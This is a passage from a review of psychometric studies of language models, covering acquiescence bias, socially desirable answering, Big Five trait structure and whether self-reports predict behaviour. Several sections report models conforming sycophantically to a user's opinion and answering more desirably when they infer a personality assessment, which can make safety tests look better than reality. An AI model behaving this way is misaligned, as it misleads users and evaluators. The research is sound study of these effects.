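A stable total can also hide unstable answers. Someone who swaps a 5 and a 3 on two forward-keyed items for the same trait gets the same trait score. *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) looked for such changes by having GPT-4o answer 50 IPIP items as American and Chinese-American characters, with the questions in different orders. Random ordering weakened the Big Five scores (a 21% drop). They held up when the question frames did not match, but the pattern of correlations among the answers did not (a 42% drop). This matters more for anyone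 who uses simulated respondents to study how answers relate to one another than for someone who only needs the five totals.

### Equivalent prompts as a measure of noise

Repeating a prompt is a poor way to estimate the error in a score, because at temperature zero the model will give nearly the same answers every time. Scores that are stable across runs can still depend heavily on the question format. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), scores correlated at .965 or higher from run to run, but direct questions and short scenarios aimed at the same traits ranked the models in unrelated orders.

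Varying the parts of the prompt that should not matter gives a better estimate. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 open models of up to 14B parameters. They ran every combination of five equivalent versions each of the character description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols. They did their own rewording of the character descriptions and based the other versions on published research. For each item, they measured how far the answer probabilities would have to shift along the scale to make two versions' answers match. On the BFI, two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E) affected the answers more than rewording the item or the character description.

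Schwager and colleagues also included five different characters, whose answers ought to differ, and calculated what share of the explained variation came from the irrelevant changes. Even in the 14B models, that share was over half for some items. The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because the character descriptions may contain little information about some traits, leaving the models little basis for answering differently. It also leaves out reversed options and all large commercial models. The method would work on those too, if researchers can sample enough answers.

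The spread of scores across equivalent prompts is the noise against which any later change has to be judged. Suppose a model's extraversion score has a standard deviation of 0.4 across reasonable wordings. A rise from 3.6 to 3.9 between two studies with different prompts could easily be due to the wording, but a rise to 4.8 would be hard to explain that way. In the validation study, the adjective prompts moved GPT-4o's extraversion far more than any of these spreads. They moved Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78 points, no more than the standard deviation Huang and colleagues found for extraversion in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Using the same prompts before and after a change can cancel some of this noise, but a researcher who has tried only one wording cannot know how much there was.

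## Response bias and trait structure across many models

Using the same prompt every time removes differences caused by wording, but it doesn't remove a model's tendency to agree with any statement. Researchers can detect this tendency by checking whether a model agrees with both an item and its opposite, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Since 2023, they have done this with a growing number of models, and have also checked whether models' answers group into the same five traits as people's.

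### Agreement with an item and its opposite

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70B version of Llama 2. They compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. For each respondent, they reversed the scores on the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average of those items from the average of the forward-keyed items. They call the result "agree bias". Consistent respondents score near zero, while a program that answers 5 to every item scores 5 − 1 = 4.

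People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, higher than almost everyone. A model gets 1.5 if, for example, it averages 4 on the forward-keyed items and 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones before rescoring, which means it tends to agree with opposite descriptions of itself. Sühr and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may be responsible. In this form of post-training, people rate a model's answers, and they may prefer a model that agrees with them.

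### Five traits that don't separate

The same team also had the models answer the BFI-2, a 60-item update of the BFI, while playing 100 different characters. They then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers vary together. Human answers form five such groups, one per trait, and within each group, answers to forward-keyed items tend to rise as answers to reverse-keyed items fall. None of the three models produced this pattern, whether the items came one at a time or all in one conversation. GPT-4 came closest, partly separating forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

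A second method starts from the expected grouping and measures how well it reproduces the data. One common measure is the comparative fit index, on which a value of .95 or more is conventionally acceptable. With all items in one conversation, the five-trait grouping reached .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2. A human sample answering the 50-item questionnaire also fell short, at .71. Splitting each trait into its three narrower facets improved the fit for people from .79 to .90 but worsened it for GPT-4 from .78 to .55, which suggests that GPT-4's answers lack the finer structure of human ones.

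The alphas gave no hint of any of this. They averaged .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, against .87 for people.

Some of the missing structure may be due to the characters. One of them is a vegan who does yoga and works in marketing, which gives the model little information about how anxious or tidy to be. The answers won't vary independently on five traits if the characters don't. The validation study by Serapio-García and colleagues had the same problem with its 50 characters.

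### Separating trait from bias

Researchers can avoid invented characters by treating each model as one respondent, but this takes many models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with 1B to 70B parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The study compared them with 20,993 people from an archive of Johnson's. Each model answered without a persona prompt and saw each item in a fresh conversation.

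Meyer and colleagues describe an answer *x* as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale and *θ* is the respondent's trait level. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b* is positive for a respondent who tends to agree and negative for one who tends to disagree, and *ε* is the residual for that item. On a five-point scale, where *m* is 3, the expected answer is therefore *θ* + *b* on a forward-keyed item and 6 − *θ* + *b* on a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level raises the first answer and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both.

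This makes it possible to estimate both quantities. If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before any rescoring, then

estimated *θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

estimated *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

Suppose a model averages 3.8 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait level is 3.2, close to the middle, and its estimated bias, *b*, is 0.6. Someone who used only the forward-keyed items would score it 3.8 and call it rather anxious, while someone who used only the reverse-keyed items would score it 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and call it rather calm. The gap between the two scores is always twice *b*. Sühr and colleagues' agree bias is also twice *b*, so the 0.6 they report for GPT-4 corresponds to a *b* of 0.3.

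The same reasoning shows what makes models differ from one another. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and the correlation *ρ* between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will be high in some models and low in others, and *ρ* will be positive. When trait and bias are independent and each average covers enough items to make noise negligible,

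*ρ* = (variance of *b* − variance of *θ*) / (variance of *b* + variance of *θ*),

and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + *ρ*)/2.

The correlations have opposite signs in people and models on every trait:

| Trait | *ρ*, all 56 models | *ρ*, 51 models whose answers vary | *ρ*, 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
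| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Five models each gave a single number for all 300 items, which is pure response bias. Excluding these models, the share for neuroticism is still about 80%.

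The confidence interval for that correlation, .51 to .80, corresponds to a bias share of 76% to 90%. The interval is probably too narrow, because Meyer and colleagues count different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents, and models such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are unlikely to be independent. But no plausible correction would bring the models near the human figure.

### What a bias share of 84% means for a score

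It would be easy to read the 84% as the part of a model's neuroticism score that is bias. In fact it describes how models differ in their raw answers, and scoring removes much of the bias if the scale contains both kinds of items. Under the same response model, a finished trait score is on average

*θ* + *b* × (share of forward-keyed items − share of reverse-keyed items).

The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so only a tenth of the bias is added to the score. A model with a bias of 0.5 scores 0.05 points too high. The BFI's openness scale has eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, so the same bias adds 0.3 points.

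The effect on comparisons between models is larger than these numbers suggest, because it also depends on how much the bias and the trait each vary between models. If the ratio of bias variance to trait variance is 84 to 16, bias accounts for about 5% of the differences between models on the neuroticism scale, and would account for about 65% on a scale keyed like BFI openness. The claim in the title of Meyer and colleagues' paper is therefore convincing for unbalanced questionnaires, but too strong for scores from the balanced inventory that supplied the correlations. Their advice to use balanced instruments or model the bias explicitly is consistent with this.

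Even with balanced scoring, the rest of the score may not measure a personality trait. In this statistical model, *θ* is anything that leads a respondent to agree with an item and reject its opposite. A language model that had learned to present itself as calm would get a low *θ* for neuroticism, just as a calm person would.

### Reliability and the share of reverse-keyed items

Meyer and colleagues next measured how strongly the items within a scale correlate across models. They added a battery of 24 risk-taking measures that 1,507 people had completed, making 29 instruments in all, and averaged the correlations between each instrument's items after the usual rescoring of reverse-keyed items. The models' average correlation fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (*r* = −.95 across the 29 instruments), a much stronger relationship than in people (*r* = −.41).

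On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked excellent, with an average correlation of .61 and alphas of .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and some alphas were negative. The response model predicts this. If *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items, the average covariance between two rescored items of a long scale is roughly

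variance of *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)² × variance of *b*.

A shared tendency to agree counts fully as consistency when *p* is 0, but cancels out when *p* is one half, leaving only the trait. If many models take a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, an alpha of .90 is therefore weak evidence of a trait, because differences in how readily the models agree would be enough to produce it.

A long balanced inventory could distinguish models reasonably well even when the average correlation between its items is only slightly above zero. With 60 items, an average correlation of .05 gives an alpha of .76. This matters for the IPIP-NEO-300, the instrument researchers use most, because its five balanced trait scales have about 60 items each.

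The pattern held across many changes of method. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they recorded its reply or its probabilities, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions, and it was nearly the same in models above and below 7.5B parameters. Negated wording did not explain the result either. In one of the impulsivity questionnaires, only one of the 30 items contains an explicit negation, and leaving out the negated items of the IPIP-NEO hardly changed the correlations in the table.

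Behavioural tasks did no better than questionnaires. In a choice between lotteries, the position of the risky option is the equivalent of keying. If the risky option is always B, a respondent who just prefers the label B looks like a consistent risk-taker. If the position varies, that respondent will still choose B every time, while one who likes risk will choose whichever option is risky. Once the positions were balanced, the models' apparent consistency disappeared, and one task had an alpha of −.52.

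The evidence from behavioural tasks is thin, because they make up only three of the 24 risk measures in the main analysis. In one of them, the position of the options varies with whether the gamble involves gains or losses. People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a model that did the same would appear to have a position bias. Still, behavioural tests need balanced labels too, so replacing questions with choices is not enough to avoid response bias.

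### Larger and newer models

Among the 46 open models, the absolute size of the bias fell only slightly as the number of parameters rose (correlations between −.14 and −.25, none statistically significant). The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones on all the measures that Meyer and colleagues summarise, and the differences were statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism.

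How far these models still are from people depends on the comparison. The proprietary models were as biased as a typical individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Over all the instruments with both kinds of items, the average person's bias was 0.09, against 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. Meyer and colleagues prefer this comparison with the average person because averaging removes the noise in people's answers. But averaging also cancels real biases, since a person who agrees too readily offsets one who disagrees too readily, so the comparison with individuals seems fairer.

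Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and Meyer and colleagues treat their results as descriptive. They also list other limits. They tested only default behaviour, so their results don't contradict the validation study, which relied on persona prompts. They set the temperature to zero throughout, used only post-trained models, and measured only personality and risk. Their response model also leaves out other response patterns, such as always choosing the middle of the scale.

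### Models that agree and models that disagree

Meyer and colleagues found that some models agree too readily and others disagree too readily, whereas all of them should lean towards agreement if post-training simply taught models to please people. They conclude that neither sycophancy nor any other familiar effect of post-training explains the bias well. This weakens Sühr and colleagues' explanation, which was based on three models that were all biased in the same direction.

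Language models also show response bias outside personality tests. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, the yes-or-no format raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means agreement, so they seem to have favoured the word itself. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested reasoning about probability and found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

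Some of the bias estimated by the response model may be a sensible reaction to the items. A chatbot that has never been to a party could reasonably reject both "I love large parties" and "I avoid crowds". Its estimated *b* would be negative, even though it had paid attention to the content of both statements. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many items presuppose a body or a will, and that the instruments may therefore not be valid for models. This explanation doesn't apply to lotteries or to the five models that gave the same number 300 times. Researchers could test it by giving the same models balanced items that make sense for a chatbot.

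### Socially desirable answers

A respondent can also give whatever answers make a good impression. People generally regard low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits as desirable, so such a respondent would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", whereas one who agrees with everything would agree with both.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models' answers became more desirable when a prompt contained more questions. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

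| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All eight models showed the effect in a comparison of one question with ten. It was largest in GPT-4 (1.06 human standard deviations) and Llama 3 (0.98), and smallest in Llama 2 (0.18). Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them, or changing the temperature made little difference.

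Salecha and colleagues think that models given several questions infer that someone is assessing their personality. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5, which showed a smaller effect, did so 45% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answer to a single question about as much as asking five questions at once did. A model asked a single question has no earlier answers to follow, so the whole effect can't come from continuing a pattern in them. But a prompt that mentions a personality survey may simply make the model produce the kind of answers that appear in published surveys, so the result doesn't show that the model wants to impress anyone.

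To separate desirability from agreement, Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points on the first and 0.37 on the second. If a growing tendency to agree adds to the shift in one version and subtracts the same amount in the other, averaging the two removes its effect and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points. Desirability would then account for most of the effect. This estimate is rough because the reverse-keyed version contained negations, which models often misread.

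Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to reduce the effect by changing the answer format. They had nine models play 50 characters with known trait levels, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. They measured socially desirable responding as the average difference between the two sets of trait scores, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across characters.

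With ordinary rating scales the difference was consistently large. The alternative was a set of 30 pairs of statements about different traits, in which the model had to indicate which statement described it better. Okada and colleagues matched the statements in each pair for desirability to within 0.18 points on a nine-point scale, which made it hard for the model to look good by choosing one over the other. The paired format reduced the difference substantially while largely preserving the characters' intended trait levels, though its success at both varied by model.

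The experiment shows how far a model can shift its answers on request, but not how far it shifts them unasked. A model that already gives flattering answers under the honest instruction has less room to shift them, so a small difference could be falsely reassuring. Using characters with known profiles reduces this problem, because researchers can compare the answers given under the honest instruction with the intended profile, but a default model has no known profile.

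### 244 models and one shared profile

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argued on conceptual grounds that models' test answers do not fully satisfy any of six defining characteristics of personality. A later study by the same researchers, *Personality Without Persons?*, covers 244 models from 49 families, the most of any study so far. They first assessed five Big Five inventories for content validity, meaning whether the items are relevant to what they are supposed to describe. The original items, written for humans, were not valid enough by this measure, but items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient level. The researchers then gave the best inventory to all 244 models.

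Better items did not produce distinct personalities. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, and the rest was variation within models. Such small differences make the models hard to rank, as they did for Huang and colleagues' four models on agreeableness.

Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable. They correlated with each other at .92 or higher, so a model's score on one nearly determined its scores on the other three. In people, different traits are only weakly correlated. This failure is more serious than the one Sühr and colleagues found, because it doesn't depend on invented characters.

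Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Their results suggest that post-training systematically shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. If it shifted some models further than others in this direction, models that score higher on agreeableness will also score higher on conscientiousness and openness, and the three traits will appear as a single factor.

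A general habit of agreeing could merge traits in the same way as desirable answering if most of the items are forward-keyed. Neuroticism scores can distinguish the two, because a habit of agreeing raises them along with agreeableness scores, while desirable answering lowers them as agreeableness scores rise.

GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly show the shared profile. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports their BFI scores, each averaged over 20 runs. Their agreeableness scores were 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27, against a human average of 3.66. Their neuroticism scores were 1.96, 1.98 and 2.11, against a human average of 3.04. A habit of agreeing can't explain the low neuroticism scores, because more than half of the BFI's neuroticism items are forward-keyed, so agreeing would have raised the scores. An earlier paper, *AI Psychometrics*,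 found the Big Five profiles of six English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous".

### Whether the accounts fit together

Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to a bias that raises some models' scores and lowers others', while Zierahn and colleagues emphasise a desirable profile that models share. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how models differ and the second concerns what they have in common. For example, three models could have true agreeableness levels of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.0, and biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. All three are agreeable, yet bias accounts for about 95% of the variance in their scores.

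This also exposes a gap in Meyer and colleagues' argument against desirability as an explanation. They find little trait variance, and reason that desirable answering would produce it by making a model accept one item and reject its opposite. But an equal shift toward desirable answers in all models adds nothing to the variance of either component. Low trait variance is therefore evidence that models differ little in how desirably they answer, though they could all be doing so to a similar extent.

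The one real conflict is that Meyer and colleagues found models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint, whereas a shared, strongly desirable profile should put them well away from it. The number of questions per prompt may explain this. Meyer and colleagues asked one question per conversation, and GPT-4 also scored fairly close to the midpoint, between 2.87 and 3.64, when Salecha and colleagues showed it one question at a time. Its desirable profile appeared when it saw many at once. The mix of models probably matters too, since Meyer and colleagues' set includes several very small ones that barely respond to content. Giving the same large set of models a balanced inventory both one question at a time and many at once would resolve the conflict, but nobody has done this yet.

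If this explanation is right, a model has no single default profile even for a fixed set of items, because presenting one item at a time gives a different profile from presenting twenty together. A description of a model's profile would have to include how many items it saw at once. Comparisons within one model are less affected by this problem, since a researcher can hold that number fixed.

Models with similar Big Five scores may still differ in other ways. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are, five times each. They divided the variation in these ratings into agreement among the models about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive responses to particular words, and noise. The distinctive responses accounted for 16.9%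 of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. They were also coherent across qualities, since a model's unusual ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from another model's.

The response model for questionnaires has no term for such differences. If a model consistently agrees with an item more than its trait level and bias would predict, the formula includes the excess in *ε*, along with the noise. Kriegmair and Wulff could separate the two because they repeated every rating. One answer per item at temperature zero is not enough to do this. Their word ratings are not personality traits, and they leave open whether the ratings predict anything about a model's behaviour. But the ratings show stable differences between models even after a general tendency to rate high or low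 is removed, and a Big Five total would average out most of these differences.

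## Whether Big Five scores predict what a model does

A company that wants a quick check on a model before release might accept the problems above if the scores still predicted the model's behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion*. They first measured how post-training changes the scores, then compared 12 post-trained models' scores with their choices in tasks that psychologists use with people.

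### Base and post-trained versions

Han and colleagues gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals) to six base models with 1.5B to 8B parameters and to the post-trained version of each. Each model answered each item three times with each combination of three system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) and three temperatures, for a total of 27 answers per item.

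The post-trained versions were more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Differences in extraversion and conscientiousness were not significant. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a set of scores came from a post-trained model. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, so one standard deviation more openness multiplies those odds by *e*^1.48, or about 4.4, if the other scores stay the same. They misread this coefficient as the distance between the two groups when they write that post-trained models score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness.

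Post-training also made the scores more repeatable. Their variability fell by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, although the drop for agreeableness was not significant. In the post-trained models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, which mostly matches the pattern in people. In the base models, only the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were significant.

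The trained profiles could reflect a developing personality, but socially desirable answering would produce the same pattern. The summary of *The Personality Illusion* for a 2026 machine-learning conference describes these profiles as more socially desirable. Only the models' behaviour can show whether the profiles reflect more than socially desirable answering.

### Twelve models and four tasks

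The 12 models were the six small post-trained ones and six larger ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the 235B version of Qwen3. Each did four tasks under the same 27 settings:

- In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- In an implicit association test, it matches names from two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad". A lopsided matching counts as bias.
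- In a confidence task, it answers factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names, and states its confidence, then states it again on review. This gives two measures: calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) and self-consistency (whether the two ratings agree).
- In a conformity task, it answers a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Switching sides counts as sycophancy.

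Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the association between each trait and measure. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less. The researchers then estimated the associations in the models and checked whether the directions matched.

About 24% of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This share ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and was not distinguishable from chance for any trait. If there were no real links, only about 5% of the associations should be significant. The excess may reflect real links that differ from the human ones, or standard errors that are too small because the 27 runs of a model are not fully independent.

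Larger models matched the human directions somewhat more often, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was significantly above chance, and it is weak evidence that Qwen is an exception. If none of the 12 models had a real relationship, the chance that at least one would score significantly above 50% would still be 1 − .975¹², or about 26%.

### How weak links and separate sessions affect the test

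In a June 2026 follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues, who include much of the same team, raise two objections to this kind of test. One is that the Big Five predict single acts only weakly, even in people. The other is that the models took the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations, linked only by the same settings.

Human traits predict behaviour only weakly, which explains why few associations were significant but not why their directions were random. Suppose a trait and a behaviour correlated at .20, near the top of the usual human range, across a model's 27 runs. The standard error of the estimate would be about 1/√(27 − 3) = .20, so the estimate would be significant only about 17% of the time. But it would have the right sign about 84% of the time, and nearly all the significant estimates would have the right sign. Han and colleagues' regressions included several traits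 at once, which makes the signs less certain, but 52% with the right sign is still far below what a link as strong as those in humans would produce.

The second objection is more serious, because the analysis of each model relied on small differences among its own 27 runs. If these differences are random, there is no reason for a slightly higher openness score in one conversation to go with different behaviour in another. Kocielnik and colleagues found that when models took the BFI twice under matching settings, the two openness scores correlated at only .01 across settings. This was the most extreme case among the traits. In standard test theory,

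largest possible correlation = √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour),

so a score with a reliability of .01 could not correlate above .10 with even a perfectly measured behaviour.

Han and colleagues' results for individual models therefore show that chance variation in a model's scores does not predict its behaviour. They don't show whether models with higher average agreeableness scores also give way to users more often. Ranking models depends on this comparison between models, which requires testing many models rather than running each one many times.

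### A questionnaire about one behaviour

For their own test, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, people's behaviour follows from their intentions, which are shaped by their attitude to the behaviour, the pressure they feel from others (the subjective norm), and how much control they think they have over the behaviour.

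Each item specifies the target, action, context and time of the behaviour. For example, the respondent rates whether they intend to turn cards over carefully in this game, rather than rating "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

The researchers wrote two policies for each of the four tasks. In the card game, for example, the policies were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and in the conformity task they were using independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. A model answered questions about one policy and then did the task, and its behaviour score measured how closely it followed that policy. The 27 settings and two policies gave about 54 runs per model on each task. The prompts never told the model to act in line with its answers.

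Across 11 models, the correlations for the most predictive scale in each task were:

| Task | Scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Conformity | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit association | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the correlation with behaviour averaged .40 over the first three tasks, counting two scales per task. This is similar to the .25 to .50 found between people's intentions and behaviour. The Big Five did no better than chance. The best trait for each of these three tasks correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07, and 3 of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, one of them in the expected direction. Noisy scores can't fully explain this failure, because the Big Five still predicted almost nothing when persona prompts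 had raised their alphas to about the human level.

The average of .40 leaves out the implicit association test, and including it lowers the average to .25. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the negative correlation on that test (−.59) fits the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also say that stated attitudes and implicit associations usually have a weak positive correlation in humans, about .15 to .25. Human research therefore gives little reason to expect −.59, and counting that result as a success makes the theory very hard to refute.

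The comparison also favours the new questionnaire, because its items name a policy and the researchers then score how well the model's behaviour fits that policy, while the Big Five items mention no policy. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and say that specificity is the advantage they wanted to test. That is reasonable, but a question about seeking gains in a card game may be a better measurement, a stronger hint about how to play, or both.

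### Two clusters behind one correlation

Kocielnik and colleagues show that, for three of the four tasks, a model's runs form two separate clusters, one for each policy. Suppose a model rates independent judgement at about 6 out of 7 and deference at about 3, and its behaviour matches the first policy 90% of the time and the second 40%. The correlation over all 54 runs will be close to 1, even if ratings and behaviour are unrelated within each cluster. It will be close to −1 if the model more often follows the policy it rated lower.

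Such a correlation rests on a single comparison between two policies, so the 54 runs are much weaker evidence than 54 independent observations would be. Strong positive or negative correlations are also easy to get this way. Over all four tasks, the correlation averaged .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Clustering among the runs also affects the significance tests. Kocielnik and colleagues report that 41 of 77 correlations (53%) were significant in the direction they expected, and compare this with the 2.5% that chance would produce. But when the runs form two well-separated clusters, nearly every correlation is significant, and up to half would have the expected sign by chance. The positive average shows that agreement was more common than disagreement, but its narrow confidence interval (.37 to .43) overstates its certainty.

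One of their own checks is more informative. For each setting, they correlated the difference between a model's ratings of the two policies with the difference between its behaviour after each. The correlation for the card game rose from .22 to .46, so a stronger preference for seeking gains went with a larger increase in risk-taking. For conformity, it fell from .47 to −.02. The check doesn't work for the confidence task, because its two policies (keeping confidence accurate and keeping it stable) are not opposites. The card game therefore provides the best evidence that specific intentions predict behaviour within one conversation, although its original correlation was the lowest of the three.

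### A stable tendency or an earlier answer

A model's questionnaire answer can agree with its later choice because a stable tendency from training shapes both. The two can also agree because the questionnaire and answers are still in the context when the model chooses. A model that has just written that it intends to rely on its own judgement may then do so, even if it had no such tendency before.

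A simple model shows how separate conversations help to distinguish the two. Let *S* be the stable tendency, *A* = *S* + *e* the questionnaire answer, and

*B* = *aS* + *cA* + *u*

the later behaviour. Here *a* is the effect of the stable tendency and *c* the effect of having the answer in the context, while *e* and *u* are unrelated noise. Within one conversation,

covariance of *A* and *B* = *a* × variance of *S* + *c* × variance of *A*.

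In separate conversations, *c* is zero and only the first term remains, so any agreement that disappears came from the context. Whatever agreement is left may come from a stable tendency or from something else the two conversations share, such as the system prompt.

On conformity, the agreement disappeared completely. The average behaviour, which doesn't depend on how the runs cluster, shows why. Kocielnik and colleagues report these averages for the two tasks on which the questionnaires had a clear effect:

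| What came before the task | Cards turned over | Switched to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 8.9 | 55% |
| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 | 17% |
| Questions about avoiding losses or judging independently | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about seeking gains or deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |

Asking models about independent judgement almost eliminated conformity, and even asking about deferring reduced it. Some models, including Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, almost never switched answers when the questions were in the same conversation, but did so in most cases when the questions were in a separate one. A safety test that asks a model about its independence and then measures its sycophancy in the same conversation could therefore make the model look much safer than it is.

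The Big Five row may be the most surprising, because that questionnaire doesn't mention cards or users' opinions. Taking it greatly changed the models' average behaviour, but the scores did not predict that behaviour. Researchers who want to know how a model normally acts should measure its behaviour in a fresh conversation, even if the questionnaire seems irrelevant to the task.

In the card game, the correlation fell from .22 to .12, a drop too small to be statistically significant. The correlation was weak to begin with, so the test can't show clearly whether it came from the context.

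On the confidence task, most of the correlation remained when the conversations were separate, but three models accounted for most of it. The correlation was .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen3 235B and .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and no higher than .15 for seven of the others. Over all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a significantly positive average correlation. The average for Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from .72 within one conversation to −.14 across separate ones, which is another reason to doubt that it was a real exception.

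The implicit association result held up best, but it shows a mismatch between what the models endorse and what they do. Their associations were strongly stereotyped in both kinds of conversation, and the questions beforehand made little difference. If a model endorses unbiased matching but matches names in a stereotyped way whatever the policy, it gets a high rating and a poor match for the unbiased policy, and a low rating and a close match for the stereotyped one. That alone produces a strong negative correlation. The mismatch therefore seems to be stable, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that trying to suppress a bias makes it worse.

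### Comparing models with one another

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the models' average scores with their average behaviour, using eight pairs of a Big Five trait and a task. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as would be expected of people. Models with higher openness scores showed more stereotyped associations, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and the other pairs gave no reliable result. The researchers suggest that self-reports could still help people choose between models. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison covered only 11 models and only one of the eight pairs clearly gave the expected result.

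Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models directly and treated each as one individual. They used scales on sexism, racism and morality. These scales are narrower than the Big Five but, unlike the questions about the card game, they don't name a particular act. Each scale had a matching task that resembles something people ask chatbots to do.

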